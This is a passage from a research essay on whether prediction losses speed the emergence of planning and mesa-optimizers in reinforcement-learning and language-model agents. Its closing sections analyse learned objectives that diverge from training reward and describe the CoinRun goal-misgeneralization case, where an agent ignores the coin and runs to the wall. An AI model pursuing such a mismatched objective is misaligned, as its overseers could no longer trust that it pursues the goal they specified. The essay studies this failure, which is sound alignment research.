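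The form of the loss can matter too. In Breakout, a model trained to match pixels predicted clear images without the ball. Models trained to match features from the value network usually learned to predict the ball early in training. The pixel loss could therefore be low long before the model was useful for planning.

Better features might explain part of this result, because the agent's policy also takes the world model's latent state as input. But one experiment suggests that features don't explain everything the model adds. The agent did worse than the ordinary agent when it received the model's latent state and predictions but took no imaginary steps, and better when it took one imaginary step per move. To measure how much the next-state loss contributes through features, researchers would need to compare the losses in agents that take no imaginary steps.

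The poor result without imaginary steps is also an example of helpful information hindering learning. Chung and colleagues suspect that the critic relied on the value estimate it received from the model, so the network never learned a good encoding of the game. Randomly hiding the model's predictions 20% of the time restored normal performance. A prediction loss could similarly delay planning by giving the agent an easier way to get reward.

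*Thinker* provides less evidence about whether planning would emerge in an ordinary network, because its designers supplied much of the planner. The agent has a separate model to query, a way to go back to the current position, and a summary of the results so far, such as the highest return found after each action. The agent didn't learn to plan when the researchers removed both this summary and its memory. It also failed when it had a memory but received neither the summary nor the model's suggested policy and values.

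The comparison with other agents wasn't at equal computing time either. *Thinker* took about seven days to train on a workstation with two A100 GPUs, while a DRC took two days and solved 92% of levels after the same 50 million frames. In seven days, the DRC could have played about 175 million frames. At two days per run, the 75 runs of the proposed experiment would take 150 days on one workstation, and longer with search. A research group with a modest cluster could do this.

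### Can reward alone train a model?

A prediction loss would be less important if reward usually trained a model anyway. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) showed in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* that reward can do this. They gave an agent real observations in only some frames. In the others, a second network generated a substitute from the previous observation and the agent's action. The policy's input didn't indicate which observations were real. Both networks trained on reward alone, and no loss compared the second network's output with the real observation.

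In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. It succeeded when it saw only 10% of frames, and about half the time when it saw 5%. To check whether the second network had become a model, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and then tested them in the real task. Some of these policies could swing up the pole and balance it for a while. The best models that emerged from training on reward beat a model of the same size trained to predict observations, but not a prediction model ten times as wide.

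The models were accurate only where accuracy helped the agent earn reward. In one model, the pole balanced at a slant. In a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model predicted the effects of moving down and right but not of moving up or left, since those two directions were enough to get around. A planner evaluating a move to the left would have had no reliable prediction to use.

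The experiment also supports the idea of a deadlock. An agent that sees only 10% of frames has to act on predictions in the other 90%, so the model affects most of its actions from the start and reward improves the model immediately. When the agent saw most frames, it didn't need a model and never learned one. Most Sokoban and Atari agents are in a similar situation because they receive a new observation at every step. The DRC shows that reward can train transition rules even then, but it could use those rules during its repeated ticks.

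Hidden information might have the same effect as missing frames in more realistic environments. A robot that loses sight of a person behind a wall benefits from predicting where the person will reappear, even if it never compares plans. But Freeman and colleagues' agents used their models only to fill in the present and had no way to generate and compare possible futures.

### Does general competence require a model?

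Richens and colleagues make a stronger claim, that there is "no model-free path" to agents that can pursue many long-term goals. Their theorem about reconstructing a transition function from an agent's choices assumes that the agent is competent at goals with up to $n$ sub-goals, sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and that every state is reachable from every other.

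A robot that sometimes fails to open a door illustrates the idea behind the proof. An observer offers it a choice between two goals, to succeed at most $k$ times in 100 attempts or more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it chooses "more than $k$" up to about $k = 70$ and then switches, the door must open roughly 70% of the time.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. The proof only needs the agent to be competent at a small set of either-or goals, not at every goal of that length. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound, but the average error of the reconstructed model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

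The requirement for many goals is more serious. Freeman and colleagues give a counterexample with a single goal, balancing an upright pole on a cart. They chose random numbers for the equations of motion and worked out a controller from those equations. For a wide range of such numbers, the controller balanced the real pole. An agent with one task can therefore succeed with a model that is almost entirely wrong.

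Even a general agent can fail to model rare events. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the theorem allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points for an outcome with a probability of 1%. This error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the outcome as impossible.

The published follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes the assumptions about full observation and deterministic policies instead of disputing the conclusion. A more basic objection is that the agent may never use the model to plan, a limit that Richens and colleagues acknowledge.

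### Why a necessary model need not come first

Even if every sufficiently general agent ends up with a transition function inside its network, that function could have developed in several ways, because the theorem describes only what the agent's policy contains at a given level of competence. A prediction loss might train this model first, and reward might then train the agent to use it. Reward might instead improve a crude model and a crude planner together, one step of lookahead at a time. Or the agent might learn separate habits for many goals and later replace them with a shared model because this takes fewer parameters.

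All three histories can produce the same final policy, but they differ in when planning appears. In the first, the agent has an accurate model before it plans, so planning could emerge abruptly once reward trains the agent to use that model. In the second, planning and prediction improve gradually together. In the third, the agent may be highly competent long before it plans, and an observer who reconstructed a model from its choices would mistake its habits for a working transition function.

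Applying the reconstruction method to copies saved during training wouldn't show which came first either, because the method only detects knowledge that affects the agent's choices. An agent with a closed gate could have a nearly perfect transition function in its activations and still choose badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss what such an agent knows, and that probes may find it.

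The two methods would be more informative together. Researchers could train an agent to pursue many goals in a maze, once with a next-state loss and once without. To use invented numbers, probes might decode the transition function after 5 million steps while the agent's choices reveal it only after 15 million, which would mean the network encoded the function for 10 million steps before using it. If such a gap appeared only with the loss, it would be direct evidence that the loss trained the model before the agent used it to earn reward.

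## Language-model agents that learn prediction before reinforcement learning

A language model learns to predict before it earns any reward for acting, so it is a natural place to look for parts of a planner that prediction has trained first. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns from a very large collection of text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network minimises

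$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. Later, developers let the model act, for example by typing commands, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks.

Pretraining has no reward objective alongside it, so it isn't strictly an auxiliary loss. But it avoids a weakness of many auxiliary losses, which train a transition function in a branch that the policy never uses. A language model's predictions and actions are both text, so the same layers and output head produce both. The policy may still not use what those layers encode about the consequences of actions.

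### What pretraining may already have trained

Much pretraining text describes actions and their results, as in recipes, repair manuals, bug reports and stories. A model can better predict how a sentence about a dropped glass continues if it represents the glass and what dropping does to it. Pretraining can therefore train a state encoding and a transition function that depends on the action.

The evidence for the state encoding is good in at least one simple case. Ma and Rui (2026) recount in *Where's the Plan?* that Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a representation of the board in a transformer trained on the board game Othello, and that changing this representation altered the network's behaviour.

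Pretraining probably leaves a rougher transition function. Writers usually report what somebody did, and rarely what would have happened if that person had acted differently, so pretraining text covers some actions much better than others. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tested small open models in two environments. ALFWorld is a simulated household in which the agent types commands to find and use objects. In τ² Bench, the agent does customer-service work by talking to a simulated user and calling software tools. Before any training in these environments, the models predicted the next observation correctly in fewer than 20% of cases.

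A pretrained model can also suggest candidate actions, though 43.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid. It is less certain that the model can evaluate outcomes. It may have learned from text which outcomes count as success, but GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the studies below, has no critic. GRPO samples several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that receive a higher reward than the group's average.

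A language model can carry out much of a planning loop in writing. It can write down a predicted state and predict a further step from it, and the text can then influence which action it chooses. Pretraining thus gives a language model rough versions of most of a planner's parts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will compare the outcomes of several actions before choosing one.

### Rewarding accurate predictions of the next state

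Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML) improves the transition function before the agent trains on task success. The model first plays through the training tasks, which yields records of a history, an action and the observation that followed. It then receives the history and the action, writes some reasoning, and describes the observation it expects. For ALFWorld, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }1-\cos\big(E(\hat s_{t+1}),E(s_{t+1})\big)<0.2\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

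$\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted observation and $s_{t+1}$ is the real one. $E$ is a separate embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. In τ² Bench, predictions of the user's reply can differ more from the real one. For the output of software tools, the reward measures word overlap instead, because a missing field barely changes the embedding.

RWML therefore uses reinforcement learning twice, first to reward accurate predictions and then to reward completed tasks. The first stage relies on pretraining. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get a reward of zero, so it must already predict well enough to succeed occasionally.

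On 512 unseen examples from each environment, accuracy rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.9% to 73.8% in τ² Bench. A prediction counted as correct if it earned the training reward. Human judges, who didn't know which model had written each prediction, applied a stricter test and accepted only predictions with all the information critical to the task. On that test, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ² Bench.

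One published example shows why the stricter test matters. The agent needed a knife, and the trained model predicted that a countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop held forks, a spoon and two butterknives, but no object that the environment listed as a knife. The prediction was close in meaning, but an agent that relied on it to plan might walk to the wrong place.

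The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed, averaged over three runs. The ALFWorld agents started from Qwen2.5-7B and the τ² Bench agents from Qwen3-8B.

| Training after pretraining | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for well-formed output only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Predicting the exact text of the next observation | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
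| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Exact-text prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML alone raised success in ALFWorld by 19.6 points without rewarding the agent for completing tasks, so better prediction changed how the agent acted.

However, the agent may have learned only which commands work. The share of invalid or inefficient actions fell from 59.3% to 39.5% in ALFWorld, and that of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8% in τ² Bench, but an agent can avoid invalid commands by habit, without predicting their outcomes.

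The gain that remains after training on task reward, 6.9 points in ALFWorld and 5.7 in τ² Bench, is harder to attribute. The RWML agents had an extra stage of training, and the control that rewarded only well-formed output stopped before the task-reward stage. Exact-text prediction is a partial control, since it used the same interaction data and gained little or nothing over task reward alone.

The benefit also depended on the starting model. On τ² Bench, Qwen2.5-7B had difficulty using what it had learned to make better decisions, while two stronger models improved substantially. A usable transition function may therefore not be enough if the model is poor at using predictions to choose actions.

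### Predicting what the next decision needs

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the next observation is often the wrong prediction target. Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has to heat a cup and put it in a cabinet, and is standing in front of a closed microwave. If the agent heats the cup, the next observation only confirms that the cup has been heated. The agent would benefit more from knowing that in this environment it can heat the cup without opening the microwave, and that the cup stays in its hand.

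Agent-Authored World Modeling builds targets of the second kind in three steps. The model first writes three proposed rules about how the environment works and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A retrieval system then finds three records of past transitions for each rule and each question. Finally, another language model uses these records to correct the rules, answer the questions and write a short paragraph about the dynamics that matter for the decision. The agent learns to produce this paragraph from the current situation.

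The researchers compared this with training on the next observation. Both methods used the same transitions, including the results of three extra actions from every state, so the data covered some actions the original agent hadn't chosen. All the agents then imitated 32 successful trajectories and trained on task reward. The table shows their success rates in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

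| Model and earlier training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, no prediction stage | 74.0 | 59.4 |
| 1.5 billion, next observation | 76.8 | 67.2 |
| 1.5 billion, agent-authored targets | 83.1 | 73.4 |
| 7 billion, no prediction stage | 84.6 | 70.6 |
| 7 billion, next observation | 86.7 | 73.2 |
| 7 billion, agent-authored targets | 90.1 | 76.6 |

The order of training mattered more than these results suggest. When Cai and colleagues removed the imitation stage from the smaller model, its success rate in ALFWorld was 71.6% with task reward alone, but 13.2% when next-observation training came first. With agent-authored targets instead, the rate was 70.6%, which avoided the collapse but did not improve on task reward alone. These targets still helped in WebShop.

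A prediction stage can therefore make later reinforcement learning worse. One possible reason is that the model becomes so likely to write observations that it rarely writes a successful series of commands, which leaves GRPO few successes to reinforce. In the RWML experiments, exact-text prediction also ruined the agent's performance at first, but training on task reward then raised it to 80.4%. That model was larger and learned from different data, so the two results don't show when an agent can recover.

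Some of the advantage of agent-authored targets may come from the stronger model that writes them, which had 30 billion parameters in the main experiments. When the seven-billion-parameter agent wrote its own targets, its success rate in ALFWorld after imitation alone was 52.3%, compared with 49.6% for next-observation training, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The targets can also be wrong. People checked a small sample and found that the transition records supported the claims in 70% of cases.

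The target also differs from a transition function, which gives the next state for a particular state and action. The model receives no proposed action, and the paragraph it writes describes general rules. An agent could use these rules to work out a next state, but the loss doesn't train it to do so repeatedly.

### Predicting before acting

In WMLLM, a method for optimization problems, the agent has to commit itself to a prediction each time it acts. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, mainly tested it on designing molecules. The agent proposes a molecule, predicts five of its properties and an overall score, and then submits it to an evaluator that returns the real numbers. The reward for each step is

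$$r_t=(1-\alpha)\,s(x_t)+\alpha\,\big(1-D(\hat o_t,o_t)\big)$$

where $s(x_t)$ is the score of molecule $x_t$, $D$ measures the difference between the predicted results $\hat o_t$ and the real ones $o_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of prediction.

This reward, unlike an auxiliary loss, gives the agent an incentive to propose molecules whose properties are easy to predict, even if other molecules would score higher.

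With 3,000 evaluations, the best molecule found by an agent that used tools without making predictions scored 4.07 on average. Requiring predictions raised the average to 4.33, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 4.39, a further increase well within the variation between runs. Most of the gain therefore came from making an existing model write predictions, not from training it to predict better. In a preliminary ALFWorld test, the complete method scored 43.6%, compared with 30.0% without predictions.

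WMLLM doesn't require the agent to search using its predictions. Under the instructions for molecule design, the agent must write a candidate, then a prediction, and immediately call the evaluator. It can learn from a surprising result when making its next attempt, but it has no step for rejecting a molecule with a low predicted score.

### How the targets compare with those of earlier agents

These designs repeat choices that researchers had already faced with images and latent states.

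| Target | Closest earlier choice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the next observation | Predicting pixels | The policy shares all the layers that make the prediction |
| RWML's description with a similar meaning | Predicting the next latent state | A fixed outside model supplies the target vectors |
| Agent-authored rules | Value-equivalent models | Language models decide what matters, and nothing ensures correct values |
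| WMLLM's predicted scores | Predicting reward, with the action as an input | Accuracy counts towards the reward for acting |

Exact-text prediction has the same weakness as pixel prediction, because it penalizes a wrong object number as readily as an error that would ruin the plan. RWML allows different wording. It also avoids the collapse that can occur in latent self-prediction, because its embedding model is fixed and a constant description can't match the vectors of many different observations. But if the threshold is too lenient, a vague description may still earn the reward.

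Like value equivalence, agent-authored targets are meant to capture only what affects decisions. They also share its drawback, since a paragraph written for one task may leave out facts that another task needs. WMLLM's target, a score, is narrower still. The score can help rank molecules, but the agent can't apply a transition function to it to look another step ahead.

Unlike MuZero, these language-model methods have no built-in search, so the agent can compare predicted futures only in the text it writes or through computation inside the network.

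### Planning written out in text

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer or action. An agent plans in its chain of thought if it writes down possible actions, predicts their results, and uses those predictions to choose between them. The text can be as long as the problem requires, so the model's number of layers doesn't limit how far ahead the agent looks.

Accurate next-state prediction doesn't show that an agent compares the predicted results of different actions before choosing one. In RWML, the prompt names an action and tells the model to predict its result. When the same model later has to choose an action, it may write no prediction or consider only one option. Cai and colleagues' agents wrote longer reasoning after training on agent-authored targets than after next-observation training, with an average output in ALFWorld of 98.7 tokens compared with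 57.8. Examples include reasoning about whether an action is possible, but longer reasoning doesn't necessarily compare alternatives.

A written plan might also have no influence on the action. One could test this by replacing a written prediction with a false one and seeing whether the agent chooses differently, which would be the equivalent of intervening on activations. WMLLM's comparison with and without predictions comes close to this test, but writing predictions could also help by making the model use more computation on each molecule.

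Single-step accuracy is also a poor measure of how reliable longer plans are. If each step were predicted correctly 67% of the time, independently of the others, all five steps of a plan would be correct only 14% of the time. With the invented payoffs from the earlier payoff-threshold example, that accuracy would justify looking two steps ahead but not three.

### Planning inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run through the network's layers, which produces one token. Planning within a forward pass leaves no written trace. RWML's accuracy can't show whether the model plans this way, because the model writes out reasoning before it predicts, and its correct answers may depend on that text.

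*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a network's representation of a future word as a latent plan only if it causes the network to write that word and also influences the words leading up to it. Decoding a future word from the network isn't enough, because a probe could predict the next several outputs of a model that only counts in twos.

In their simplest test, a model continues the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the internal features for the planned word made the correct article less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed.

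Rhyming needs a longer plan, because the last word of a line constrains all the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that after a line ending in "grab it", the model had two candidates for the next rhyme, "rabbit" and "habit". Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in the Qwen-3 models, which often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

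Ma and Rui looked for the coming rhyme in models' activations at the line break, before the second line starts. Probes could predict the rhyme from these activations in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models. They then replaced the activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, though they used only five pairs of poems. It had almost no effect in the other models, which still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models had a plan at the line break.

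*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering the models' activations changed both the planned word and the words leading up to it. The disagreement may come partly from the method, since steering can make a model follow a plan it wouldn't have formed by itself. Hanna and Ameisen also saw more planning in their models when they steered them.

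All these tests concern a single future word. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how many steps of lookahead a model can learn to do in one forward pass. The model was given a list of connections that formed a star, with several equally long branches leading out from the centre, and the name of the node at the end of one branch. It had to answer with the first node on that branch, which it could find only by tracing the connections. The training loss applied only to this answer, and each model was trained on problems of a single depth.

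A small transformer trained from scratch learned to handle three steps. Much larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 reached seven using examples in its prompt, without written reasoning. These figures are generous, because a model passed a depth if it beat guessing for at least one number of branches.

The models' main difficulty was discovering the method. Large models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve some of these deeper problems. Saparov and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained small transformers on a mix of shallow and deep problems, and those models learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. The contrast supports the earlier argument that planning is easier to learn when its depth can increase one step at a time.

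The task was far easier when models wrote out their steps. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to trace the path in a chain of thought solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. That training included the intermediate steps, so the models didn't have to discover them from the final answer. Pretraining data contains many worked solutions of this kind, so reinforcement learning may produce written planning more easily than planning inside a forward pass.

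## Judge when mesa-optimizers become reachable

The last judgement is how early in training a mesa-optimizer could appear, and whether prediction losses make it appear earlier. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed a toy model of when a learned optimizer is worth building. Prediction losses could affect one part of this model by making a learned optimizer easier to build.

### The 2019 model

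Training can make an agent capable in two ways. It can tune the network's habits for each kind of situation, or it can build a network that works out what to do once it is in the situation. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in units of optimization power, which they measure in bits. One bit halves the set of options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The model is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P-f(x)\ge 0$$

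- $N$ is the number of different instances in the environment, such as Sokoban levels. Each instance needs a completely different policy.
- $P$ is the total optimization power that training applies. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the optimization power that the trained network applies by itself in each instance. The network's limited computation puts a ceiling on it.
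- $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ that training must spend to build a network capable of $x$.
- $x^*$ is the value of $x$ that gives each instance the most optimization power in total. The model assumes that training selects it.

Training uses the remainder, $P-f(x)$, to tune habits, and must divide it among all $N$ instances. The network's own search isn't divided, because the network applies all $x$ bits to whichever instance it is in. Search therefore does better relative to habits as the environment becomes more varied.

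Hubinger and colleagues assume that $f$ hardly depends on $N$, since a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. They also admit that it is hard to say what counts as one instance. Two Sokoban levels with different walls may need different solutions, even though most of the habits that avoid trapping a box work in both.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Let $P=1000$ and let $x$ be at most 20. A network without search requires nothing extra, so $f(0)=0$. For any other $x$, let $f(x)=K+10x$, where $K$ is the fixed amount needed to get any search to work, including the transition function and the loop. Each bit of search adds another 10.

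Without search, each instance gets $1000/N$ bits. With search, it gets

$$\frac{1000-K-10x}{N}+x=\frac{1000-K}{N}+x\left(1-\frac{10}{N}\right)$$

If $N$ is above 10, this total grows with $x$, so the best amount of search is the maximum of 20. The total is then $(800-K)/N+20$, which exceeds $1000/N$ when

$$N>10+\frac{K}{20}$$

In the model, a learned optimizer does better than habits alone when $N$ is above 20 if $K=200$, or above 12.5 if $K=50$. In an environment with 15 instances, habits alone provide 66.7 bits per instance. Search provides 60 bits if $K=200$ and 70 if $K=50$, so the lower fixed overhead makes search the better option.

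Prediction losses would lower $K$. If a next-state loss has already trained a transition function that the policy can use, less remains for reward to train. The loss can't reduce $K$ to zero, because reward still has to train the search loop and its connection to the action. Even if $K$ were zero, search would need more than 10 instances to be worthwhile.

$P$ cancels out of the comparison, so longer training doesn't change these thresholds once $P$ is large enough for full search, which takes 400 bits with $K=200$ and 250 with $K=50$. At an earlier stage, with $P=300$, the agent with $K=200$ could use only 10 bits of search, and search would be worthwhile only if $N$ were above 30. The agent with $K=50$ would already have its final threshold of 12.5. To the limited extent that the model describes timing, a lower $K$ therefore makes search worthwhile sooner.

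However, the model ignores the path that training takes. It compares finished networks and assumes that training finds the best one. The formula treats a fixed requirement of 200 bits the same whether it consists of many small changes that each raise the reward slightly or of changes that do nothing until the last one is in place. Gradual training could easily accumulate the small improvements, but it might never complete a set of changes that raises the reward only at the end.

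Hubinger and colleagues call a related effect subprocess interdependence. Training adjusts each parameter given the current values of the others, so components that are useful on their own tend to develop before components that depend on many others. A next-state loss changes this order because a transition function then reduces the training loss before the rest of the planner exists.

### The argument about timing

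Together, the cost and the path suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Search raises reward only when several parts work together.
2. Prediction losses train some of these parts early, before search has raised reward.
3. Reward then has less left to train, so search starts to pay earlier in training.

If all three are true, mesa-optimizers come within reach earlier in agents with prediction losses than in agents without them.

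**Short plans may help from the start.** This is an objection to the first premise, since reward might train one-step lookahead early and then deepen it. Some architectures make such learning easier. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour learned optimizers, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. The DRC has such a memory, and its repeated layers already supply much of the loop that planning needs.

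Each additional step of lookahead still has to pass its own threshold before it improves the agent's performance, and a prediction loss can help the model pass each one sooner. The loss may slightly speed up every stage if planning deepens gradually, and may determine whether planning appears at all if there is a real deadlock. The objection therefore makes the likely effect smaller in agents like the DRC, but doesn't reverse it.

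**Planning has appeared without a model loss.** The objection here is that although prediction losses can train parts of a planner early, this may not matter. In the DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for 2 billion steps, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million, or 3.5% of the run. A prediction loss could therefore have brought this benefit forward by at most 70 million steps.

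But Sokoban is a favourable case for learning from reward alone, because its rewards are frequent and it has no randomness. In an environment where the agent might play for a long time before its first reward, reward and the critic provide little training signal at first, while next-state prediction can start immediately. We therefore can't tell from the DRC results how much time a model loss would save in a harder environment.

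The second premise also fails for some losses regardless of the environment. If the transition function sits in a side branch, the policy's part of the network may still have almost everything to learn. A value-equivalent loss provides little training signal until the agent finds rewards.

**Better features may make search unnecessary.** A prediction loss that improves the agent's world model can also improve its habits. In terms of the 2019 model, good features let one habit cover several instances, which reduces the effective $N$. If the loss lowers $K$ from 200 to 50 but also reduces the effective $N$ from 15 to 12, habits alone provide 83.3 bits per instance and search provides 82.5. A network without search is then still slightly better, despite the lower $K$.

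Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why habits will probably not be enough in every environment. The first is that tuning habits didn't scale in games such as chess and Go, where the best programs at the time relied on a hand-written search. The second is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general method for solving mazes can have a shorter description than the list of turns for a single long maze, so training might produce the general method even if the agent only trains on that maze.

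The second reason is weaker than it looks, because gradient descent adjusts a network of fixed size and depth rather than searching for the shortest program. Any layers the network uses to compare options are unavailable for better habits. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expect a penalty on computing time to make learned optimizers less likely. The limit is looser for language models, which can write out as much reasoning before they act as their developers allow.

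The third premise is therefore the least certain. It holds only if the loss does more to reduce the computation that search needs than to improve habits, which probably varies between environments. The premise is most likely to hold where the rules stay the same but the situations keep changing, because a learned transition function remains useful in situations for which the agent has no habits.

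### A plan is not yet search for an objective

Even if prediction losses make planning emerge earlier, a planning agent may not meet the search-based definition of a mesa-optimizer. It could store a plan without comparing it with alternatives, and researchers still disagree about whether the DRC's way of choosing between paths counts as search.

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the DRC shows that mesa-optimizers exist. Part of their case is that its evaluation of paths differs from the training reward, because the strength of a path leaves out the penalty for each step. The weights that choose between paths are also biased. When two routes are equally good, one down and then right and the other right and then down, the network tends to choose the first because its weights for "down" are slightly larger.

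Neither difference does harm in Sokoban, but both show that a network can select plans by a standard that only approximates the reward. Still, a slight preference for "down" is a modest example of an objective, and one could equally call it a flaw in the planning mechanism.

Hubinger defended including search in the definition in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that to estimate how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer, one has to know what an optimizer looks like on the inside, which a definition based only on behaviour doesn't provide. He also expects training to find search because it generalizes well and is relatively simple.

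The definition excludes some systems that most people would say pursue a goal. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a guided missile. The missile may represent and track its target with a simple world model, but if it calculates its course from a formula, it never compares alternatives and so has no goal under the definition.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that current networks may resemble a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster relies on habit instead of searching through a tree of variations. Years of such searching shaped those habits, so they approximate the results of search or contain pieces of it.

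These criticisms matter here because prediction losses could help train either kind of system. A next-state loss could help a network learn the model that a missile-like controller needs, and a value-equivalent loss could help it learn the kind of quick judgement a hurried grandmaster relies on. Either system could competently pursue the wrong thing without meeting the definition.

Hubinger and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They mainly worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Search is still worth testing for separately, because an agent that can compare new plans may reach its objective in ways that nobody saw during training. But an agent that fails the test may still pursue the wrong objective.

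### Where the objective comes from

The reward that developers specify doesn't become the agent's objective automatically. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship in two lines, on the assumption that the learned optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb E\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

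Training selects the parameters $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ does best on the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$. The network selects that policy because the policy does best on the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training does not compare the two objectives directly, so any mesa-objective that leads to the right actions during training does equally well.

Auxiliary losses add terms to the first line, and some of these terms train outputs that a planner could use to evaluate plans.

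| Loss | Evaluation it offers a planner | How the evaluation can go wrong outside training |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state prediction | None | The planner has to get its evaluation from elsewhere |
| Reward prediction | The reward expected immediately | It may respond to something that always accompanied the reward |
| Critic | The return expected from each state | It may also respond to landmarks on the way to the reward |
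| Value-equivalent model | The rewards and values of predicted states | Its transition function may also leave out what a correct evaluation needs |

Next-state prediction is neutral between goals, because the same transition function can serve a planner whose goal is to put boxes on targets or one whose goal is to put them in corners. It still affects which goals are easy to represent. If the latent state leaves out the colour of the boxes, a planner can't aim for the red one.

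Language models are a partial exception, because much of their pretraining consists of predicting what people write, and people have goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one option over another. A network could reuse this judgement to make its own choices, so text prediction might supply candidate objectives as well as a model of the world.

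One of Hubinger and colleagues' examples shows how reward prediction differs from value prediction. A button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the agent earns reward for lamplight. An agent whose objective is to press the button behaves the same in training as one whose objective is for the lamp to be lit. But the reward arrives only when the lamp lights, so a head that predicts immediate reward has to respond to the lamp. A good critic also assigns a high value to the moment just after the press, because the lamp will soon turn on.

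The reward head and the old critic both gave correct evaluations in training. Now suppose someone disconnects the button. A planner with an up-to-date transition function and the reward head would predict that pressing achieves nothing and could look for another way to light the lamp, while a planner that relied on the old critic would keep pressing.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that reward prediction could reduce this kind of problem. They imagine a system with a hand-written search and a model that learns to predict the base objective directly. Training then penalizes a wrong prediction even if it happens to produce a good action. An auxiliary reward head offers this advantage only if the planner uses it. A planner that emerges in the trunk could develop a separate evaluation, as the DRC did, and we could not then infer the agent's objective from the head's accuracy.

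Even when the planner uses the reward head, the head can learn to predict something that always accompanies the reward in training, because the data don't distinguish the two. This is one cause of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its reward specified.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in a game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

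The researchers then examined the critic's value estimates across 950 images. The estimates were much higher for positions near the end of the level than for earlier ones, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to value the end wall. The actor had learned something different. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

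A planner that used this critic to evaluate its plans would have had a clear but wrong objective, to reach the wall and stay there. It would also have behaved differently from the agent's existing habits. A reward head would probably have been ambiguous too, since every reward in training came at a coin beside a wall.

A value-equivalent model could have made the mistake harder to correct. In the training levels, such a model could leave out the coin and still predict every reward from the distance to the wall. If the coin then moved, the planner would need a new transition function as well as a new evaluation. A loss for predicting the next image penalizes leaving out the coin, so it would push the network to track the coin, but it wouldn't train the agent to pursue it.

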